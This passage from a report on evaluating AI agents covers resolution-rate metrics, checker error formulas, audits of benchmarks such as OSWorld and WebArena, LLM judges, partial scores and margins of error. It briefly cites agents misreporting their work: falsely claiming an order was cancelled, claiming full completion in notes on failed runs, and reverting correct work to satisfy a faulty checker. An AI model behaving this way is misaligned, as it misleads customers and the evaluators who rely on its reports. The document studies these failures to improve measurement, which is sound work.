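| Doesn't answer a clarifying question from Fin | Not a resolution |

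Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution and acknowledges in *Was that helpful?* that detecting resolutions directly affects its revenue. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

These rules can give the opposite result from a check of the records. If an agent falsely tells a customer that it has cancelled an order, and the customer says thanks, the case counts as a confirmed resolution, but τ-bench would score the run as 0. An agent that correctly refuses a refund may succeed on τ-bench, but the case won't count as resolved if the customer then insists on speaking to a person.

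Intercom also measures how many customers start a new conversation within 24, 48 or 72 hours of a resolution. This can reveal some problems the resolution rate misses, but only if the customer notices them quickly. In τ-bench's shop, a refund to a credit card takes five to seven business days. A customer waiting for a refund that the agent never arranged might not write again until well after 72 hours.

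The rate also depends on which conversations the company includes. Fin's *Reporting metrics & attributes* defines three rates that are easy to confuse. Suppose that a company has 1,000 conversations and Fin has a chance to resolve 800 of them. It resolves 520, and another 80 customers leave before getting an answer or after reacting badly to one. Then:

- resolution rate = 520/800 = 65%
- automation rate = 520/1,000 = 52%
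- deflection rate = (520 + 80)/800 = 75%

The deflection rate includes the 80 customers who left without a resolution, because they also didn't reach a member of staff. It can help a company plan its staffing, but it is a poor measure of success.

A new definition can raise the success rate even if the agent stays the same. Zendesk, another customer-service software company, distinguishes "contained" resolutions, where no person had to step in, from "verified" ones, where further signals confirm that the outcome was satisfactory. Before 18 May 2026, its automated resolution rate counted only verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) adds contained resolutions to the rate, though the company still charges only for verified ones. An agent with 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would go from 40% to 60% under the new definition.

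Even when a company verifies a resolution, it may do so without hearing from the customer. A Zendesk help page describes counting a resolution after 72 hours without activity if an AI evaluation finds the reply relevant, although a relevant reply can still be wrong.

### When the customer stops replying

Counting silence as a resolution means inferring that the customer got what they needed, but customers also go silent when they give up, find the answer elsewhere or decide to phone.

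Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied this problem in chats with human staff. Some customers wrote a question while waiting and sent nothing after a member of staff replied. They might have read the answer and left satisfied, or left before it arrived. Across 17 companies, an average of 22% of conversations were ambiguous in this way, ranging from 3% to 70%.

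At one telecom company, 24.4% of conversations were ambiguous. A classifier using the message text estimated that the customer had abandoned the chat in 51.8% of these, or 12.6% of all conversations. As far as the researchers know, all companies assume that such customers received service, which makes their quality figures look better than they are. The percentages don't apply to AI agents, which usually reply without a long queue, but their conversations can also be ambiguous, because a customer who gives up after a bad answer can leave the same record as a satisfied one.

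Repeat contacts and customer ratings provide more evidence, though they can disagree. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) measured both in a field study at the online retailer Alibaba. When staff chose to step into an AI agent's chat, the rate of repeat contact fell by 3.2 percentage points, although the evidence for this was weak (p < 0.1). But customers also rated these chats 0.524 points lower.

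Expert reviews can find errors that customers don't report. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a live support agent had an average daily automation rate of 84.4% to 87.8% in the weeks after its launch. In an earlier trial of the agent, experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the interactions they reviewed, compared with 25.9% in the control group. Few of the errors were probably serious, since a separate review found critical errors in only 0.7% of 722 conversation segments.

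When a request involves changing the records, the company can also check the agent's promises against its own database. Nobody has to work out the right outcome in advance, but for the same reason the check can't detect a refund that the policy didn't allow.

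## How often the checker is wrong

Every kind of checker, from a database query to an LLM judge, gives some wrong verdicts. Like a medical test, a checker has two error rates, one for each true condition. Let s be the agent's true success rate, f the share of true successes that the checker fails, and p the share of true failures that it passes. Then:

measured rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)p

Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks, and the checker marks 10% of the successes as failures and 5% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. The checker is wrong on 75 of every 1,000 tasks, but the two kinds of error partly cancel out in the score.

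The same checker does much worse with very weak or very strong agents:

| True success rate | Measured rate | Passes that are wrong | Failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% | 1% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 85.8% | 0.3% | 67% |

False passes almost double the weak agent's score. The strong agent loses nine points to false fails, which make up two thirds of its recorded failures. Even a perfect agent would score only 90%. False fails therefore become the larger problem as agents improve.

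An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

s = (measured rate − p) / (1 − f − p)

In the example, (0.475 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives 50% again. Errors also shrink the measured differences between agents by the factor in the denominator, so with this checker a real gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5. The correction works only if f and p are right for the agent in question, and they can vary a lot between agents.

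### Audits of failed runs

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). The agent had done the task in 10.7% of the runs. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, for example because the environment blocked the agent from completing it.

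| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that involve images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions to research on the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

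WebArena's tests rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of the single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts. OSWorld's tests missed valid alternative solutions, even in the repaired version of the benchmark. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work. WorkArena, which compares fields in server records, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but with so few runs, its true rate of wrong verdicts could still be as high as 14%.

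Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, independently labelled all 150 runs using the screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 where they agreed. For the remaining 46 runs, the researchers kept the label that both models gave.

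Estimates of the share of wrong verdicts on the 104 runs ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the two models and two human groups. The researchers deliberately included all the disputed runs, so this range is probably wider than it would be on ordinary runs. Still, the overall figure of 15.3% depends partly on who labels the runs.

The audit can't estimate false passes, because it sampled only runs that the benchmarks had failed. It also doesn't give f, which requires the number of true successes, including those that the benchmarks had passed. Most of the web runs were by older models, such as GPT-4o. If the tests stayed the same, a stronger agent would get fewer failing verdicts, and a larger share of them would be wrong.

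In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed every failed run by GPT-5.5 in four settings on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. All four settings gave the model a structured memory, and two also gave it guide text that described useful steps for many of the tasks.

| Setting | Passed by the checker | Successful after review | Points recovered | Missed share of successes |
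|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 5.45 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with guide text | 49 | 61 | 7.27 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 8.49 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with guide text | 51 | 63 | 7.27 | 19.0% |

The last column equals f if every run the checker passed was a real success. If some were false passes, there were fewer true successes, and f is higher than the column shows. The reviewers didn't examine the passes, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

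The checker's errors also distorted the comparison between settings. With 15 steps, the guide text appeared to make no difference, but after review, runs with it had three more successes than runs without it. With 25 steps, review reduced its advantage from eight tasks to six. Neither corrected difference is statistically significant, and each setting had only one run per task.

Reviewers overturned a failure only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted equivalent wording, harmless extra text, a different order if the request didn't specify one, and changes to the site that the test had missed. They gave the most weight to the state of the site and the least to the agent's notes. This ranking matters because, in the setting with the most successes, the agent claimed 100% completion in its notes for 7 of the 102 runs that remained failures after review.

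### Why the remaining runs failed

Both teams also looked for the cause of each real failure. Of the 122 that Dong and colleagues confirmed, 39.3% came from poor checking or ignored feedback, 35.2% from planning and 13.9% from carrying out actions, such as clicking the wrong control. The most common pattern, found in 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

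Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 102 failures. In 32 of them, the agent scrolled up and down without finding anything new. In 13 it ran out of steps before reaching the page or state it needed, in another 13 it answered too early, and in 8 it left a form or edit incomplete.

Dong and colleagues suggest using a simple program to detect repeated actions on an unchanged screen, though they haven't tested one. It would need to allow for pages that are still loading. Causes of failure are harder to label than verdicts. The two LLM judges in their audit agreed on 92.7% of verdicts but were much less consistent about causes.

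### Runs that pass without doing the task

Finding false passes requires looking at how a checker treats bad work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this and other problems. It has sections on two kinds of validity:

- Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.
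- Outcome validity means that the checker passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task.

The checklist's third section covers reporting, including whether a benchmark's developers disclose its known flaws and estimate their effect. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

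The original τ-bench passed an agent that does nothing on 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. On the airline tasks, it scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. The tasks it passed require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged, but the do-nothing agent never looked up the booking or replied to the customer.

Since such an agent completes no tasks, s is 0 and its measured rate is p. But the 38% doesn't apply to ordinary agents, because an agent that wrongly changes a non-refundable ticket alters the database and fails, which is the mistake these tasks are supposed to catch. The result shows that the tests score a proper refusal the same as no service. Sierra has since revised many of its tasks, so the percentages describe the original version.

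Other checks accepted wrong results for different reasons. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, tested each program with random numbers but always used the same data shapes and memory layout. Programs that would have failed with other shapes could pass, which inflated the measured rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, treated the command SLEEP in a database log as evidence of one kind of attack, but the command appeared there even if the database had never executed it.

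The checklist also exposed false fails. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. XLANG Lab dealt with faults of this kind when it repaired the benchmark.

Even good tests can give wrong verdicts if the software that reads their results has a bug, and reading the tests won't reveal it. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the checkers of 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and excluded 45 because of confirmed defects. In 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the software counted skipped tests as passes. In SWE-bench, an empty test report could receive full credit, so an agent that changed nothing could pass.

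### Comparing scripts with LLM judges

*AgentRewardBench* compared scripted checks and 12 LLM judges with the verdicts of six experts, using 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. It reports precision, the share of passed runs that actually succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that passed (1 − f).

The benchmarks' own checks, which were mostly scripts, had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The most precise LLM judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. It missed far fewer successes than the benchmarks' checks, but three in ten of its passes were wrong.

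The effect on WebArena scores was large:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | WebArena's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated all four agents, and WebArena's checks underrated them. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher. The reversals amount to only two or three runs and could be chance. But the judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and Llama 3.3 by only 5, so no single correction would suit all four agents.

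The judge often treated the agent's statements as true. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent added the right cereal to the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

These models are old, and precision depends on the agents as well as the judge. The example checker at the start of this section has a precision of 95% with an agent that succeeds half the time, but only 49% with one that succeeds 5% of the time. We therefore can't use the 70% limit to predict how a current judge would do with current agents.

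Expert labels are also open to dispute. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. If the experts were too generous, the scripts missed fewer real successes than their recall suggests.

### Stronger models as judges

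Rosset and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built an LLM judge called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria from the request alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and compares them with what the agent claimed. It separately checks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the basket.

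The researchers tested the checker against two older ones on runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and outside annotators labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web.

| Judge | Model | False passes, in-house set | False fails, in-house set | False passes, outside set | False fails, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
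| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

A stronger model greatly reduced the older judges' false passes but increased their false fails. The Universal Verifier had the fewest false passes on both sets, though it rejected almost a third of the successful runs. Its developers had used the in-house set to improve it, so the 8% from the outside set is the fairer estimate of its false-pass rate.

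These error rates can't simply be applied to another agent. With a GPT-5 agent on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's own judge, WebJudge, gave a success rate of 62.0% and the Universal Verifier gave 48.6%. Correcting each score with the judge's error rates from the outside set gives:

- WebJudge with o4-mini: (62.0 − 40) / (100 − 12 − 40) = 46%
- Universal Verifier: (48.6 − 8) / (100 − 31 − 8) = 67%

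The two estimates should be about the same, but they are 21 points apart and in the opposite order from the original scores. At least one judge must have had different error rates on the GPT-5 agent's runs. The outside set is also small, so its error rates are uncertain.

### Agreement with people

A high agreement rate can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Ishmam and Marino report that their scripts for TimeWarp agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of 768 runs by an agent given detailed plans. But only 11 of those runs counted as failures, so a judge that passed every run would have agreed with the scripts about 98.6% of the time. Two checkers can also agree because they make the same mistake.

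Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that passes everything. On the outside set, the Universal Verifier's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.58. The human annotators' kappa with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57, so the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

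Human annotators make mistakes too. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the judge's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure, after the reasoning revealed something they had missed. Some may also have deferred to a confident explanation, so the verdicts they gave before seeing the reasoning are better evidence of the judge's accuracy.

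### What the judge can see

The effect of screenshots depends on what other evidence the judge has and how well it can use the screenshots. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's 150 verdicts and 13 of Claude's. GPT-5.5 then found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. Without screenshots, a judge has to rely more on the agent's own account of what happened.

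*AgentRewardBench* varied how it showed the final page to a judge based on GPT-4o mini:

| Evidence of the final page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Text outline of the page | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The screenshot slightly improved precision and the text outline improved recall, but the judge had lower precision with both than with the screenshot alone. The researchers suggest that the extra information distracted it. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so a current one may do better with both. Evaluators should still keep all the screenshots, because people need them to review the verdicts.

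### Check programs written by a model

A model can also write a script that does the checking. This is cheaper than having a person write one, and the script gives a fast, repeatable verdict. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written scripts with direct judging by a model on tasks in workplace services such as Slack and the issue tracker Linear. DeepSeek Flash either wrote a script for each task or read the records and judged each final state itself.

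The programs passed 3.5% of the 99 failed final states, while the fresh judgments passed 31.7%. But the programs also passed only 77.8% of the 36 successful final states, compared with 98.6% for the fresh judgments. In a separate timing test, a program typically took 0.58 seconds and a fresh judgment took 20.69 seconds.

The formula gives the scores that agents of different strengths would get with these error rates:

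| True success rate | Measured by the programs | Measured by fresh judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 38% |
| 50% | 41% | 65% |
| 90% | 70% | 92% |

The programs are far more accurate for the weak agent, while the fresh judgments are far more accurate for the strong one. The researchers created the failed states by planting faults in successful ones, so the failures were probably harder to spot than most. On ordinary endings, averaging the accuracy rates for successes and failures gives 99.0% for the judgments and 92.1% for the programs. Written rules, not people, determined the correct verdicts, but GPT-6 Astra agreed with the rules in 191 of the 192 cases it could decide.

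Some programs also broke when the starting data changed. Two had stored the identifier of a user called Elena. When the name referred to a different user, they rejected both valid results.

A wrong verdict can also spoil good work if the agent acts on it. In one run, the agent correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the checker rejected the result. The agent then moved two issues to the old team, and the checker accepted the change.

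Yin and colleagues tested check programs written by 19 models on many valid and invalid solutions to 222 tasks. When the models all used the same scaffold, their programs accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. The valid solutions included deliberate variations, so the programs might reject fewer valid solutions in ordinary runs.

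The researchers analysed records from nine models and found that most false fails came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In one bank task, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools omitted a harmless lookup. The model had never confirmed that any complete solution would pass. Other programs passed the model's own tests, but only because the test solutions shared the program's mistaken assumptions.

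### How to test a checker

An evaluator can find many of these errors before running a real agent. Suppose the task is to move a customer's appointment from Tuesday to any free time on Wednesday. Four test runs would cover the main risks:

| Test run | What it does | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing agent | Stops immediately | Fail | The test accepts the starting state or a missing result |
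| Known-good solution | Moves the appointment to 10:00 on Wednesday | Pass | The task is broken or the test rejects everything |
| Near-miss | Books 10:00 on Wednesday but leaves the Tuesday appointment in place | Fail | The test looks only for the new appointment |
| Unusual valid solution | Cancels the old appointment and makes a new one for 15:30 on Wednesday | Pass | The test expects a particular time or the original booking number |

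If the right result is to change nothing, the test needs other evidence, such as a message explaining the refusal. The evaluator should also run an agent that does nothing on the whole benchmark and publish its score, so readers know how many points require no work.

VerifierBench adds two tests of the checker. The evaluator can run the checker several times on the same final state to confirm that the verdict stays the same. One Terminal-Bench task failed this test. The evaluator can also remove one condition from the checker and see whether the verdict on any test run changes. If no verdict changes, none of the test runs covers that condition. In the appointment example, removing the condition that the Tuesday appointment must be gone should make the near-miss pass.

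Real agents will still do things the evaluator didn't expect. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends looking for odd patterns in trial runs. An easy task that agents consistently fail may be broken, and if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

People should then review random samples of passes and failures. At least two reviewers should judge each run independently, with access to the final state and screenshots but not the checker's verdict. After recording their verdicts, they can read the checker's reasons and re-examine any disagreements.

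Let m be the measured rate, a the share of reviewed passes that were wrong, and b the share of reviewed failures that were wrong. The estimated true rate is:

s = m(1 − a) + (1 − m)b

Suppose the checker passes 60% of runs, and reviewers find 4 errors in 100 passes and 15 in 100 failures. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 63.6%. The same reviews give the two error rates:

- f = (1 − m)b / s = 0.06 / 0.636 = 9.4%
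- p = ma / (1 − s) = 0.024 / 0.364 = 6.6%

Reviewing only the failures would have given an estimate of 66%. With samples of only 100, the true share of failures the checker marked wrongly could be from about 9% to 23%, so an evaluator who needs a precise correction has to review more runs.

To compare two agents, the evaluator should sample each agent's runs separately to estimate how often the checker is wrong. An exact-match test may wrongly fail an agent that answers in full sentences more often than one that replies with a single word, even if both do the same work.

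## From individual runs to a reported score

A checker gives one verdict per run, and the evaluator then combines the verdicts into a score. The same runs can produce very different scores, depending on how the evaluator treats unfinished work, repeated attempts and missing tasks.

### Full or partial credit

In the *OSWorld 2.0* paper of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks (its binary score) and had a partial score of 54.8%.

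The completed tasks contributed 20.6 points to the partial score. The other 34.2 points came from the 79.4% of tasks that the agent didn't complete, so its average credit on those tasks was:

(54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4 = 43%

On a task with 27 equally weighted checks, that is about 12 checks. In the expenses task, for example, an agent might find the receipts and match them with the bank charges but never submit the claim.

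A partial score alone is a poor measure of how many tasks an agent completes. A score of 54.8% could come from an agent that completes 54.8% of the tasks and does nothing on the rest, or from one that does about half of every task and completes none. An agent that misses one check out of 27 on every task has a partial score of 96% and a binary score of zero.

The two scores can also rank agents differently. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer of the tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

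Partial scores are most useful when few agents finish anything. In OSWorld 2.0's comparison of models by task length, every model had a binary score of zero on tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes. If a new version of an agent also scores zero, a developer can't tell from the binary score whether it is an improvement, but a partial score may show it.

Partial scores also depend on how the test writer divides up the task. Suppose a task has three easy checks and one hard one. An agent that passes only the easy ones gets 75%, but if the writer splits the hard requirement into three checks, the same work gets 50%. The binary score is zero in both cases.

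### Current scores on OSWorld 2.0

The OSWorld 2.0 scores of 60% to 73% that companies reported around August 2026 are partial scores. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, called the 73% for Simular's agent Sai a "success rate" and concluded that roughly three quarters of the tasks could be handled without a person. According to Steel.dev, Sai had completed 28.25% of the tasks.

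OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% for that model. Steel.dev and Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *RSIAgent*, both list it as a partial score, with no binary score.

The highest binary score comes from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Snorkel AI is a data company that helped to develop the benchmark.

| Agent | Partial score | Binary score | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
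| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 77.67% | 44.33% | Up to 500 steps | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 68.31% | 31.43% | Up to 500 steps | Snorkel AI |
| RSIAgent | 78.98% | 42.68% | 82 offline tasks, after practice | *RSIAgent* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Simular's own result | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not given | Offline tasks | Steel.dev |
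| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own result, August release | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | June release | *OSWorld 2.0* |

These rows don't form a ranking because the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading, and some companies ran only the tasks that work offline. Even the two Claude Opus 5 entries with identical labels on the leaderboard differ by 13 points in binary score, and the leaderboard gives no reason for the gap. It also doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current agents may score higher.

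### Scoring progress through subgoals

A partial score counts the checks that pass at the end of a run. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how far an agent gets. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which an agent has to complete in order. If a task produces a file only at the end, a test of that file gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth.

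To create the benchmark, people labelled every step of a set of recorded runs with the subgoal it was for, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This took more than 5,000 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol labels new runs. Its labels for whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person.

Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld. Although OSWorld-Pro tasks have subgoals, the 75.7% gives no partial credit. It is the share of tasks in which the agent completed every subgoal that was possible. OSWorld-Pro's tasks are also harder, needing an average of 3.45 applications compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, so the lower score doesn't show that its scoring is stricter.

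Wang and colleagues also report the share of possible subgoals that each model completed:

| Model | Subgoals completed | Tasks with every subgoal completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.2% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 75.7% |

GPT-5.6 Luna completed more subgoals than Claude Opus 4.8 but slightly fewer tasks. With about nine subgoals per task, these figures imply that Luna missed two or three subgoals in a typical failed task, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed five or six. Luna's extra progress is useful to its developer, but a user who needs finished work would have little reason to prefer Luna.

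The step labels also show what to fix. For the open-weight model MiniMax M3, 39.0% of clicks made progress, compared with 89.0% for Claude Opus 5. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. A test of the final state would not have detected those wasted steps.

Scoring by subgoals has some of the drawbacks of comparing an agent's actions with a recording. Each subgoal specifies an application, so an agent that gets the same result with a different program could lose credit. The judge's errors also accumulate across subgoals. If the judge were right about each subgoal 94.1% of the time, independently, it would be right about all nine in only 58% of tasks.

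### Repeated attempts

A single run per task can't show whether an agent would succeed again. Yao and colleagues give formulas for two measures of repeated attempts. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, then:

pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − mean over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Pass^k estimates the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k estimates the chance that at least one does.

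Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight runs of a task. Of the 70 possible sets of four runs, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Pass@4 is 1, because only two runs failed and any set of four must include a success. Raising the observed success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power would give about 0.32 for pass^4, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average.

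Agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures:

| Agent | Average success rate | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks and never on the rest | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Pass^k suits work such as customer service, where many people make the same request and each gets one attempt. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can generate several versions and keep one that passes the tests. Pass@k is appropriate only when someone can recognise a success and failed attempts do no harm. It fits poorly with preparing a tax return, where the user still has to find the correct version, and with booking a flight, where four attempts may produce four bookings.

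GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on a task in all eight attempts, was only about 25%. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks much more reliably than others.

Newer agents can be much more consistent, at least on short tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks at low reasoning effort. It succeeded in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in none on the remaining six. Its average success rate was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%, and the formula gives a pass^5 of 84.0%. Nearly all its failures were on the same six tasks, so they are predictable, but another attempt would rarely help.

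Repeated runs are expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, so one attempt at all 108 tasks costs about $7,800 and eight attempts cost more than $62,000. Many published scores therefore come from a single run. Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for Claude Fable 5, but it is based on one run, which can't measure variation.

Evaluators should also say how they combined the runs. Steel.dev notes that Claude Opus 5's partial score of 70.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is an average of five runs, while Gemini 4 Argon's 69.2% is the best of three. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the five OSWorld runs. With that much variation, reporting the best of three instead of the average would add about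 1.5 points.

### The margin of error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that an agent might face, and another set of similar tasks would give a somewhat different score. For a success rate s on N independent tasks, with one run each, the approximate 95% interval is:

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / N)

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on 108 tasks, with a margin of error of ±7.6 points (13.0% to 28.2%). Halving the margin would require four times as many tasks.

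The formula fails when an agent succeeds on every task or on none, because the margin becomes zero. A common rule of thumb is that if no failures occur in N tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/N. For an agent that completes all 108 tasks, that upper limit is 2.8%.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't replace adding new ones. Aggarwal and colleagues report GPT-6 Astra's average OSWorld score, which includes some partial credit, as 90.8% ± 1.8%. The 1.8 points measure how much the score varies when the agent repeats the same 50 tasks. Its binary success rate is 87.2%, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points for other tasks of the same kind. Treating the 250 runs as 250 separate tasks would give a margin of only four points, but 48 of the 50 tasks had the same outcome every time, so the repeats added very little information about other tasks.

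Tasks that share a template cause a similar problem, because an agent that completes one of them can probably complete the others. If there are m tasks per template and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor of:

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates. For an agent that completes 70% of them, the simple formula gives a margin of ±3.2 points. The margin rises to ±4.7 points if results for tasks from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, and to ±5.8 if those tasks all succeed or fail together. Evaluators can estimate the margin without knowing this correlation by repeatedly drawing whole templates at random and recalculating the score each time.

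None of these calculations accounts for bias in the choice of tasks. If a benchmark leaves out everything that is hard to check, its interval applies only to work that is easy to check.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose agent A completes 22 of 108 tasks and agent B completes 14, which is close to the results of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If the agents had attempted separate sets of tasks, A's lead would be 7.4 percentage points with a margin of ±9.9, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

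But both agents attempted the same tasks, so the evaluator can make a paired comparison. Tasks that both completed or both failed say nothing about which agent is better. What matters is how many tasks only A completed (a) and how many only B completed (b). The margin for A's lead is:

1.96 × √(a + b − (a − b)² / N) / N

| | Only A completed | Only B completed | 95% interval for A's lead | Chance of so uneven a split between equal agents |
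|---|---|---|---|---|
| A completed everything that B did | 8 | 0 | 2.5 to 12.3 points | 0.8% |
| A and B completed mostly different tasks | 19 | 11 | −2.4 to 17.2 points | 20% |

The scores are the same in both rows, but only the first row gives good evidence that A is better. If the agents were equally good, a split of eight to zero would be as unlikely as eight coin tosses all landing the same way. Readers can make this comparison only if the evaluator publishes the result for each task.

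### Step limits, cost and scaffolds

The conditions of a test can change which agent appears to be better. Snorkel AI's leaderboard includes results for three step limits:

| Step limit | Claude Opus 4.7, tasks completed | GPT-5.5, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.6% | 13.0% |
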